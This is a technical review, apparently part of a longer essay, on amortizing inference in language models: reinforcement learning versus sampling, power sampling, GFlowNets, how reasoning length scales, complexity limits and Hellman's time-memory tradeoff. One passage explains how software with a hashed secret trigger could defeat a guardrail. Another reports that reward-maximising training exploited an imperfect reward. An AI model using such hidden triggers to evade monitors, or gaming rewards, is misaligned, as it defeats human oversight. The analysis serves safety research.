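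Yue and colleagues also measured how much sampling remained to be amortized. They subtracted the trained model's accuracy with one answer from the base model's coverage with 256 answers. The difference was about 43 points for all six reinforcement learning methods they tried, so the trained models still couldn't produce in a single answer most of what the base model could find by sampling. Training may never close some of that gap, because coverage is calculated as if someone could always pick out the right answer from the 256.

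### Reaching the same accuracy by sampling

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar results without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete solution to a power *α* (they used *α* = 4) and rescales the results to add up to one.

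Suppose a model gives the right solution a probability of 30 percent and ten wrong ones 7 percent each. The power distribution raises the right solution's probability to 0.3⁴ / (0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.07⁴), or 97 percent. But if the right solution starts at 20 percent and a single wrong one at 30, the right one falls to about 16 percent. Sharpening therefore helps only when the model gives the right solution a higher probability than each of the wrong ones.

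A common shortcut is to lower the sampling temperature, but this sharpens each token's probabilities separately and can favour the wrong first step. Suppose step A leads to one solution with a probability of 40 percent, and step B leads to three solutions with a probability of 20 percent each. With *α* = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the steps by 0.4² and 0.6², which gives B a probability of 69 percent. The power distribution weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², which gives A a probability of 57 percent. Weighting the first step correctly requires a form of lookahead, because the weight depends on the probabilities of the complete solutions that follow.

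Karan and Du used MCMC for this. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly chooses a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps either the old or the new version according to their probabilities. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block. The results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
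|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power distribution | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. But low temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that sampling gained on mathematics. The remaining 5.8 points required almost nine times as many tokens. Better algorithms have since reduced that computation without training. *Scalable Power Sampling*, by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, replaced MCMC with a method that responds over ten times faster.

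### Sixteen candidates reduced to one

The next step is to train the sampler's results into the network. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a form of sequential Monte Carlo. The model writes 16 candidate solutions in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block, and the scores determine which candidates survive. Training then makes the surviving solutions more likely, with more weight on those that the power distribution favours. The procedure uses no answer key, verifier or reward.

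On 250 MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8 percent with one answer and 79.2 percent with the 16-candidate sampler. After training, it scored 78.4 percent with one answer, which kept 94 percent of the sampler's gain. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points. The 94 percent figure is rough because differences of two or three points are within the sampling error, but the trained model clearly kept most of the gain when giving a single answer.

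Training generated 9,600 candidate solutions, and each later query needs 15 fewer, so the number avoided equals the number generated in training after about 640 queries. This count leaves out the scoring and the weight updates. The network did more than memorise answers, since it trained on GSM8K questions and improved on the harder MATH500 problems. Four models trained only on mathematics also gained between 3.5 and 5.3 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

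The size of the gain depends on the model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness. Llama 3.1 8B gained only about three points on each mathematics test.

The trained network also came much closer to the sampler's accuracy than to its distribution. The measured divergence between the network's solutions and the power distribution fell by only 21.6 percent. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match the power distribution far more faithfully than existing samplers do, but the gains in accuracy were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling works by finding solutions that are already likely under the base model, and that matching the distribution accurately adds little.

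A network can reach nearly the accuracy of a long sampling procedure without learning the distribution that the procedure was meant to sample, so high accuracy alone does not show that the network has amortized the inference.

### Whether training adds new abilities

Huang and colleagues, cited in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026), interpret a model's self-improvement as computational rather than statistical. In their view, the model gains no new information but needs fewer samples to find a good solution. This is amortization in a narrow sense, and several findings suggest that training can do more.

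Yue and colleagues found one exception. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger model R1, and this version solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples. Distillation from a stronger teacher therefore added abilities that the base model did not show, whereas reinforcement learning on the same base model had not.

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed also depends on what training rewards. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, changed the training objective to match the way people would use the model. If a user will draw *N* samples and needs only one to be right, a problem with a success rate of *p* gets its usual training signal multiplied by

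*Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)

With *N* = 64, a problem that the model solves half the time gets almost no weight, because 64 tries are already enough. A problem that it solves 1 percent of the time keeps about 72 percent of its weight. A test of this weighting used Mistral 7B, a small open model, with ordinary supervised training on answers to competition problems. Coverage with 64 samples rose from 59.8 to 67.6 percent, and accuracy with one sample fell from 15.8 to 13.5 percent. The models were trained on final answers without solutions, so some of the extra coverage could be lucky guessing. Still, training for the best single answer conflicted with training for later search.

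Counting everything a base model might eventually sample as something it can already do also overstates its abilities. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10^15 tries, too rarely for anyone to observe. If training raises the success rate per step to 98 percent, the model completes the proof 36 percent of the time. Training can therefore put a proof within practical reach even when the base model could already produce each step. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models, mostly on problems with short solutions, and they leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could let the trained model overtake the base model.

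### Sampling reasoning in proportion to its probability

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for high-reward solutions and tends to settle on a few of them. A posterior network has the harder task of giving every explanation its correct probability. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models to do this for chains of reasoning.

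Let *X* be a question, *Y* its answer and *Z* a chain of reasoning between them. The posterior probability of a chain is

*p*(*Z* | *X*, *Y*) = *p*(*XZY*) / Σ *p*(*XZ′Y*)

where *p* is the language model's probability for the whole text and the sum runs over every possible chain *Z′*. The numerator is easy to compute, but the sum is not. A GFlowNet avoids the sum by using the numerator as a reward *R* and comparing chains with each other. In the version that Hu and colleagues used, the network looks at every point where it could have ended a chain. For two such points *i* and *j*, let *q*(*i*) and *q*(*j*) be the probabilities that it writes the chain up to that point and stops. The loss for one chain is

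*L* = Σ [log (*q*(*j*) / *q*(*i*)) − log (*R*(*j*) / *R*(*i*))]²

summed over all pairs with *i* before *j*. It is zero for every chain only when the network's probabilities are proportional to the rewards, which makes them equal to the posterior.

In the garden example, a chain could be a list of the causes of the wet grass. After the network writes "rain", it can stop, leaving rain alone with a reward of 0.14, or add "sprinkler", giving both causes with a reward of 0.06. The ratio of the second reward to the first is 0.43. If the network stops half the time, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the loss for this pair is (log 1 − log 0.43)², or about 0.72. If it stops 70 percent of the time, the ratio of the probabilities is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, and the loss is zero. The loss doesn't use the total of 0.44, which the exact calculation needs.

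Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add and subtract step by step with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers, all with three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
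| Supervised | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reward-maximising reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning did badly because the reward was imperfect. The base model gave high probabilities to some nonsensical chains, and maximising the reward led the trained model to produce them. The GFlowNet spread its probability over many chains, so it depended less on any single mistake.

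The second experiment comes closer to Bayesian averaging. The model decided whether a sentence about a film stated facts or expressed an opinion. It wrote ten short reasons, gave an answer after each one, and took a majority vote. With 20 labelled examples, voting was 81.1 percent accurate, compared with 69.1 percent for supervised training. With 50 examples, supervised training was slightly more accurate, at 89.7 percent compared with 87.7 percent.

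This is the most direct evidence that training can amortize a posterior over reasoning in a language model. But the tasks were small, and accuracy fell by more than half when problems had five numbers instead of three. Hu and colleagues also point out that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it doesn't correct false beliefs.

### Short answers and "sleep"

Developers can also train models to be brief. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the data company DatologyAI (2026) trained models that answer questions about images on examples selected to be concise and correct. Its 4-billion-parameter model got 69.1 percent right with about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, got 70.4 percent right with 1,284. The concise model used one thirty-fifth as much compute per correct answer.

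Most of that factor comes from the many other differences between the two models, which were built by different developers. Compared with a model of the same size that DatologyAI trained on the unselected data, the saving was a factor of 2.3, and accuracy was 14 points higher. The concise model and the reasoning model also made different mistakes, so the concise one had not simply learned to reach the same conclusions faster. Long reasoning still did better on four of eight groups of tasks for models with 2 billion parameters, and on one of eight for those with 4 billion. DatologyAI calls brevity a form of amortized inference, but adds that this doesn't involve approximating a posterior.

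Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, do the extra computation after a model has read a text and before it uses what it read. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results in a cache that it consults later. Their models pause after each window of text, run one or more further passes over that text to improve the stored results, and then continue at normal speed.

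Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters this way. On unfamiliar code, a model with one extra pass predicted as well as an ordinary model that had read 2.1 times as much of the preceding text. With three extra passes, the factor was 2.4. When the model had already read 128,000 tokens, one extra pass slowed generation by less than 3 percent, and three slowed it by 8 percent. Training took about twice the usual compute with one extra pass and about four times with three. Before their first sleep, the models predicted slightly worse than an ordinary model.

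This kind of amortization applies to one text at a time. Someone who asks a hundred questions about a long report runs the extra passes only once, but must run them again for the next report. A system that must judge many actions in the same setting could benefit, while one that gets new background with every query would save much less compute.

### What still has to be written out

Training removed the need for many samples far more reliably than it removed the need for written steps. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 600 tokens on average before reinforcement learning and 671 after it. A single answer from the trained model replaces several attempts, but it still takes hundreds of forward passes. Because *Sharpen Without Search* trains on the sampler's complete solutions, its model also still writes out its reasoning, though it needs only one candidate instead of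 16.

The gains that remained when the model wrote almost no text came from tasks such as judging replies, where it could learn the verdict directly. In mathematics, training mostly taught the model a method, as it does in models that keep improving beyond their training length. GPT-J's method of breaking up sums partly worked on sums longer than any in training, but the model still had to write out every step.

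## Why harder questions may need more computation however long the training

If some written steps are unavoidable, the amount of reasoning should grow with the size of the problem, however much the model has been trained. Most benchmarks can't test this because their questions don't come in measured sizes the way Hex boards do, but a few recent experiments use problems that do. Theorists have also proved limits on what computing in advance can achieve, though each proof's assumptions restrict where it applies.

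### Reasoning length and problem size

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of problem. The models had to add up *n* numbers, check whether *n* brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of *n* binary digits contained an even number of ones, and return the item at a given position in a list of *n*. The value of *n* ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

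The chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew:

*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × exp(−*n*/*ν*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate for the smallest problems, *p*∞ is the rate it approaches for very large ones, and *ν* measures how slowly it falls. For addition, *ν* was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If *p*₀ is 1 and *p*∞ is 0, the smallest model adds 100 numbers correctly 2 percent of the time and the largest 76 percent. Success would fall exponentially if a model made mistakes at a constant rate, here about 3.8 percent per number for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied *ν* by about 1.6.

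The length of correct answers followed a power law, *A* × *n*^*α*. On the list task, *α* was between 0.52 and 0.57, so a list twice as long took 43 to 48 percent more tokens. Neither *A* nor *α* changed systematically with model size. On that task, *A* varied as the number of parameters to the power −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.32 to 0.25. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so within this interval it might need anywhere from 3.4 times fewer tokens to 2.6 times as many. Even with 3.4 times fewer tokens, it would use more compute per correct answer than the smallest model, because each of its tokens takes far more computation.

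In these models, then, increasing size widened the range of problems they could solve but didn't shorten the work on any one of them. That is evidence against the idea that savings from training carry over to harder queries, but it comes from a single family with an unusual history. All five models were trained to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek's R1, so they probably also imitate the length of those solutions. Laber and colleagues also note that current training methods don't explicitly reward short solutions. Their study varied only network size, which is one part of train-time compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, where models also differed in how developers had trained them, ten times the training compute was associated with far fewer tokens.

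The list task suggests that part of the growth is habit. The models wrote more for longer lists, even though finding the item at position 40 need not take more work in a list of 400 than in a list of 50.

### Other model families

Reasoning length grows quite differently in other models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical deductions of increasing depth. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth, with only modest increases. Qwen3.5 kept writing more as the problems got deeper, while Kimi-K2.6 wrote the most at a depth of about 16 and less after that. No single power law describes all of these patterns.

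Reliability on long chains varies between model families too. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that, at a chain length of 128, a version of R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right in 70 percent of trials, while gpt-oss-20b was right in every trial it finished. With only 20 trials per model, the distilled model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 48 to 86 percent.

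The kind of problem matters as much as its size. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.2 on three problems with up to about 100 items:

- whether a string of binary digits has more ones than zeros,
- whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of a chosen value,
- whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links.

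Accuracy soon fell to chance with reasoning off but was nearly perfect with it on. The number of tokens the model used when reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model did almost perfectly without reasoning, and its token count with reasoning on did not grow with the list.

The model also reasoned for longer than it had to. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its internal reasoning and told it to think in exactly 200 words, it still scored nearly perfectly on the second and third problems at the largest size, though 50 or 100 words were too few. So training could remove much of what models now write, but we would need proofs, rather than measurements like these, to show how much has to remain.

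### Bayesian inference in the worst case

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each variable depends only on its direct causes. For example, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass can form a network. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

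The proof turns a puzzle into a network. The puzzle has, say, a hundred yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". In the network, each unknown is a variable whose prior is a fair coin flip. Each condition also has a variable, which is true when the condition holds, and a last variable, "solved", is true when all the conditions hold. The probability of "solved" is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

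Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior is also NP-hard, even if the estimate may be wrong by almost 50 percentage points. A program that always got within 49 points could be used to solve the puzzle, provided a solution exists. The program would first estimate the probability that the first unknown is "yes", given that "solved" is true. If the estimate is 50 percent or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" there. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 100 percent, so some solution has "no" there. Fixing that answer and repeating the step for each remaining unknown would solve the puzzle with a hundred rough estimates.

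Simulation becomes impractical when the evidence is very improbable beforehand. With no evidence, a probability can be estimated by simulating the network a few thousand times and counting how often the outcome occurs. This also works when the evidence is wet grass, which occurs on 44 percent of nights. But if the evidence is that a puzzle with a hundred unknowns and only one solution has been solved, only about one simulation in 10^30 will match it.

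These proofs cover programs that do no computation before seeing the question, whereas amortized inference does some of its computation in advance, during training. In the worst case, this probably doesn't remove the difficulty. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if circuits of manageable size could solve all such puzzles, regardless of how much computation went into designing them, a whole hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect. A trained network is a circuit in this sense. The difficulty remains even if the network only has to learn one world model, because that model can include a switch for every possible condition, and the evidence can specify which switches are on.

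The limit also applies to models that use a chain of thought. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that chains of polynomial length can't solve NP-hard problems unless P = NP, meaning that fast methods exist for all those puzzles. If such chains could solve them, an ordinary computer could solve the puzzles quickly by running the language model.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A single forward pass may be unable to answer some questions that an ordinary program answers quickly. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process but adds no layers, so the model can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

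*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes when the model can write intermediate tokens. In the table, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | at most slightly more |
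| about *n* | also any task of following a machine with finitely many states through *n* instructions |
| any polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

These results assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the positive ones use an idealised form of attention. The claim that a single pass can't follow every finite-state machine also rests on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. An overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

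Finding the final order of five cups after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them in one of 60 ways, is easy if you write down the order after every instruction. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mathematically equivalent problem. Models that wrote a chain of intermediate steps solved every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, which is one in 60. Models trained to answer without a chain solved short lists but failed on long ones. Extra layers extended the length they could handle. Among models trained to write chains of various lengths, only those that wrote one step per instruction solved the task.

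He and colleagues also prove that, on problems like this one, no transformer can do better than guessing without the content of its chain once the input is long enough, however it is trained. Running the network a fixed number of times doesn't help, because a fixed number of shallow computations is still shallow when combined. Twenty sets of short statements from Bengio's Explainer can make a probability easier to judge, but on a problem with many dependent steps, the written work has to grow with the problem.

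Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that no chain length is enough for every problem. For any reasonable budget of *r*(*n*) ≥ *n* steps and any *ε* above zero, a budget of *r*(*n*)^(1+*ε*) solves strictly more problems. Earlier theorems already implied that *r*^9 steps solve more than *r*. Suppose that *r*^(1+*ε*) steps solved nothing more than *r* steps. Adding blank symbols to the input makes a large budget count as an ordinary one for a longer input, so the same would hold for *r*^(1+2*ε*) steps, then *r*^(1+3*ε*), and eventually for more than *r*^9, which contradicts the earlier theorems. The proof shows that problems needing the larger budget exist, but not whether any of them are of practical interest.

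The depth limit doesn't explain all the growth in the experiments. Fixed-depth circuits can add up a list of numbers or compare the count of ones with the count of zeros, so in principle a single pass is enough for both. Tomlinson and colleagues use a different theory, in which each new token can draw on only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of earlier tokens. They prove that under these limits, all three of their problems need a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The two theories therefore differ on whether one pass is enough to count ones. GPT-5.2's failure without reasoning is consistent with the stricter theory, but it could also mean that the model never learned to count in one pass.

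Nobody knows which real mathematics problems are too hard for a model to solve in a single pass. When He et al. erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows how heavily those models rely on their chains, but a model trained to answer directly might have lost less accuracy.

### Looking up causes in a precomputed table

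A large memory might make up for limited computation per query. Cryptographers have studied this tradeoff since 1980 in what is arguably the purest inference problem. Given an output of a function *f* that is easy to compute forwards, the task is to find the input that produced it, much as one infers a cause from its effect. All *N* possible inputs are equally likely, and *f* has no structure that would make the output a usable hint about the input.

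Without preparation, one has to try up to *N* inputs. With a complete table of outputs, one lookup is enough, but the table has *N* entries. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method in between. For *N* = 2^30, or about a billion inputs, it works like this:

1. Choose 1,024 starting inputs at random. From each one, apply *f* 1,024 times, using every output as the next input. Store only the first and last value of each chain.
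2. Build 1,024 such tables, each with a slightly altered version of *f*, for instance one that reorders the digits of the output. This takes about a billion evaluations of *f*.
3. To answer a query, start from the given output and keep applying *f* until the value matches a stored endpoint. Then go back to the start of that chain and recompute it. The value just before the given output is the answer. If a table has no match, try the next one.

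The search takes up to 1,024 steps in each of 1,024 tables, or about a million steps (2^20) in total, and the memory holds about a million pairs. So after a precomputation as large as trying every input, each query still takes about *N*^(2/3) steps and requires about *N*^(2/3) stored pairs.

One giant table would do worse, because once two chains reach the same value they are identical, and the second covers nothing new from then on. At the sizes above, about 80 percent of the entries in a table are distinct, so searching all 1,024 tables finds the input about 55 percent of the time. Searching four times as many would find it 96 percent of the time.

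With chains of length *t*, the memory is *M* = *N*/*t* and the time is *T* = *t*², which gives *TM*² = *N*². For a billion inputs:

| Stored pairs | Steps per query |
|---|---|
| 33 thousand (2^15) | 1 billion, the same as trying every input |
| 1 million (2^20) | 1 million |
| 34 million (2^25) | 1 thousand |
| 1 billion (2^30) | 1 |

This tradeoff between memory and test-time compute is worthwhile for anyone with enough queries. Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could break DES, the encryption standard of the time, for about $10 per key after a year of precomputation, compared with $5,000 per key by trying every key. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) describes the preprocessing as "amortized over a large number of function inversions". The inversions must all be of the same function, though. Websites exploit this by mixing a random value, called a salt, into each password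 before scrambling it, which forces an attacker to build a new table for every salt.

Nobody has proved that Hellman's method is close to the best possible. Andrew Yao proved the strongest general limit in 1990, which is that *TM* must be at least about *N*. With a million stored words and a billion inputs, a query needs at least about a thousand steps under this limit, but the best known methods need several hundred thousand to a million. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) reaches Yao's limit, but only for queries of at most about log *N* / log log *N* steps, or about six steps for a billion inputs, ignoring constant factors. Queries that short need a memory not much smaller than the full table.

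In November 2026, *Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) gave the first asymptotic improvement on Hellman's tradeoff, reducing the time by a factor proportional to log *N*. The method keeps a compact record of the values at several points along the chains, so an unsuccessful search can usually stop early. In experiments with a million to four billion inputs, it needed 1.9 to 3 times fewer evaluations than the standard tables. An earlier proof that Hellman's tradeoff was optimal up to logarithmic factors for a broad class of methods assumed that every search runs to the end of its chain.

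Yao's limit rules out answering queries with little computation when there are many possibilities. With a hundred yes-or-no unknowns and no structure, *N* is 2^100. Even after unlimited precomputation, a system with a memory of a trillion words would need at least about 10^18 evaluations per query. One pass through a network with a trillion weights performs about two trillion operations, so a query would need hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as one pass, even if evaluating *f* took a single operation.

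### Storing solved problems

Similar questions usually have similar answers, a property that a function without structure lacks. *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (Pan, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this similarity helps in a simple form of semi-amortized inference. Each query is a list of *d* numbers that defines an optimization problem. Before use, the system solves *M* problems and stores the solutions. For a new query, it takes the solution of the nearest stored problem and improves it with *K* gradient steps, small moves that each reduce the error.

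They first assume that the quantity to be minimised is shaped like a bowl with some minimum curvature. Each gradient step then shrinks the error by a factor of *ρ* or better. To end with an error of *ε*, the system can start with an error of *ε*/*ρ*^*K*, so the stored problems have to lie close enough together to guarantee that start for every possible query. Halving the distance between neighbours in *d* dimensions takes 2^*d* times as many points. Apart from constant factors, the memory required lies between

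(*ρ*^*K* / √*ε*)^*d* and (*ρ*^*K* / *ε*)^*d*

and is never less than one stored solution. With *ρ* = 0.9, *d* = 10 and an allowed error of 0.01, the bounds are:

| Gradient steps per query | Stored solutions, lower bound | Stored solutions, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 270,000 | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 20 | 7 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.9 million |
| 44 | 1 | 1 |

The upper and lower bounds on memory are far apart, but removing ten gradient steps multiplies the upper bound by 0.9^(−100), or about 38,000, and the lower bound by the same factor wherever it is above one. Gradient steps work so well on these problems that 44 of them replace the ten billion or more stored solutions needed to answer without any steps.

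Memory is a better substitute for computation when the online method is slow. Pan and colleagues also analysed problems whose objective is flatter near the minimum, where gradient steps make slower progress. For these problems, the memory needed for a given speed-up grows polynomially with *K* rather than exponentially. In tests with queries of six numbers, storing more solutions substantially reduced the number of steps on the flatter problems but hardly reduced it on the more curved one.

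The exponent *d* is the number of ways in which queries can differ, regardless of how complicated the answers are. Nobody knows what *d* would be for questions in ordinary language. If most questions vary along a few important dimensions, storage can cover many of them, but if they vary along hundreds, no feasible memory is large enough.

### How far the worst cases apply

A network doesn't store solutions one by one, so it can need far less memory than a system that does. In the curved-bowl test by Pan and colleagues, a ridge regression, a fixed linear formula gives the solution by multiplying the six numbers in the query by a 12-by-6 table of coefficients. A single linear layer with 72 weights therefore computes every solution exactly in one pass. The memory bounds are correct for a system that looks up the nearest solved example, but they don't apply to a network that has learned the formula.

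Depth limits can also be generous at realistic sizes, because they describe what happens when the input keeps growing and the network doesn't. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how large a problem a fixed number of layers can handle:

| Layers | Input length when following a finite-state machine | Points in a network when checking for a route |
|---|---|---|
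| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

By these figures, four more layers double the input length a model can handle on the first task, and two more layers double the number of points it can handle on the second. A model with 80 layers could decide in one pass whether a route exists in a network larger than any that fits in its prompt. However, the calculation shows only that suitable weights exist. In experiments on following finite-state machines, the depth that networks needed to learn the task closely matched the theory, but those networks were built and trained for that task alone. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on far smaller route problems.

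Real questions also have structure, which lets the same amount of memory save more computation per query. Hellman noted that two other classic search problems, the knapsack and discrete logarithm problems, can be solved with *N*^(1/2) steps per query and *N*^(1/2) memory. For a billion possibilities, that is about 33,000 steps instead of a million. In the garden example, the causes are independent, which removes the exponential sum. Science has advanced largely by finding such regularities, and a network trained on scientific data may learn to use many of them in a single pass.

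But training doesn't always find the structure. The networks of Shreshtth and colleagues gave confident wrong answers when they only had to recognise one of fifty sets of coefficients. More training or a better design might fix that kind of failure, whereas no network of feasible size could invert a function that has no structure.

People can also create such questions on purpose. A programmer can write software that behaves harmlessly until it receives a secret password, and store only a scrambled version of the password in the code. A guardrail could still detect the suspicious check and assign a substantial probability to harm. But to work out which input triggers the behaviour, it would have to solve Hellman's problem, and the programmer could make *N* large enough that any given amount of training would be insufficient.

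## Whether evidence from winning moves and correct answers applies to probabilities

A chess program succeeds if it plays the best move, and a language model gets full marks on a competition problem if its final number is right. Neither is scored on how confident it was. A posterior network, however, outputs only probabilities. If the evidence supports a 30 percent chance that an action will cause harm, 5 percent and 60 percent are both wrong. The exchange rates between training and test-time compute come almost entirely from moves and answers, so they might not apply to probabilities at all.

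### Choosing an answer and stating a probability

Choosing a move requires only ranking the options. A network that estimates the winning chances of three moves at 90, 60 and 50 percent chooses the same move as one that estimates them at 55, 52 and 51 percent, even though at most one set of estimates can be correct.

Majority voting can be a good method for finding answers and still discard the probability. Suppose the right probability of rain is 30 percent and a model's samples match it, with 30 percent answering "rain" and 70 percent "no rain". A majority vote over a thousand samples will almost always return "no rain". That answer will be right on 70 percent of such days, and no yes-or-no answer can do better, but it omits the 30 percent chance of rain. A guardrail that used majority voting to decide whether actions were harmful would approve every action with a risk of harm below 50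 percent.

Training for correct answers can also leave a model's probabilities wrong. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J for random whole numbers between 0 and 100, each of which should be equally likely, but the model strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded all valid numbers equally taught it to produce valid numbers but left the skew in place, because the reward did not favour the rarer ones. After GFlowNet training, which aims to match the whole distribution, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

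The same gap appears when models update on evidence. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 language models forecast events in simulated worlds, which researchers can replay many times to find the true probabilities. In one world, the strategy game Freeciv, the models read a report on a paused game, made forecasts, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. Where the fact should have moved a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often moved it too far or not far enough, which a test that scored only direction would miss, and on average their new forecasts were no closer to the true probabilities than their old ones.

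As well as choosing moves, AlphaZero and Ruoss's chess transformers estimate the chance of winning, which is a kind of amortized probability. But the experiments mainly report how well the programs play, which measures the accuracy of these estimates only indirectly.

### Four uses of extra computation

Test-time compute can do at least four different things, and only some of them bring an answer closer to the posterior.

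| Use | Example | Is it posterior inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the network's approximation error | importance weighting, MCMC | yes |
| Carrying out steps the query requires | a long sum, a chain of deductions | yes |
| Selecting among candidates with a verifier | best-of-*n* | usually not |
| Fetching new information | web search | no, it changes the posterior |

The first two leave the question and the evidence as they are. An ideal reasoner would see every consequence of the evidence at once, while a real one has to work them out, so required steps are part of inference. Another of the simulated worlds gives an example. Lee and colleagues gave the models the parameters of an epidemic and asked how many people it would infect. Putting the reported numbers into the standard equations for epidemics gave a better forecast than 17 of the 24 models. Those models had all the information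 they needed and would have gained from doing the calculation. (The researchers ran every model at its lowest available reasoning setting.)

Selection is different because it finds a candidate that passes the verifier, and that candidate may still probably be wrong. Suppose 2 percent of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier passes 95 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 solutions, 19 correct and 49 wrong ones pass, so a passing solution has a 28 percent chance of being correct. Drawing more samples makes it almost certain that something will pass, but it doesn't change that chance. A system would be seriously wrong to report a solution with confidence because it had searched through thousands.

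Halder and Pehlevan's theoretical model makes the difference exact. The student's samples come from a correct posterior, and in the full version the judge picks a sample with probability proportional to exp(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the sample's score and *T* controls the randomness. With many samples, the selected answers follow the posterior multiplied by exp(*r*/*T*). The result is a new posterior under Bayes' rule only if exp(*r*/*T*) is the likelihood of some real evidence. Importance weights meet this condition because they come from the probability model itself, but a judge's scores generally do not. Halder and Pehlevan also find that the judge that gives the smallest error is usually not the one that matches the truth, because biases can cancel. Such a judge helps produce an accurate number, but the samples it selects are useless as a measure of uncertainty.

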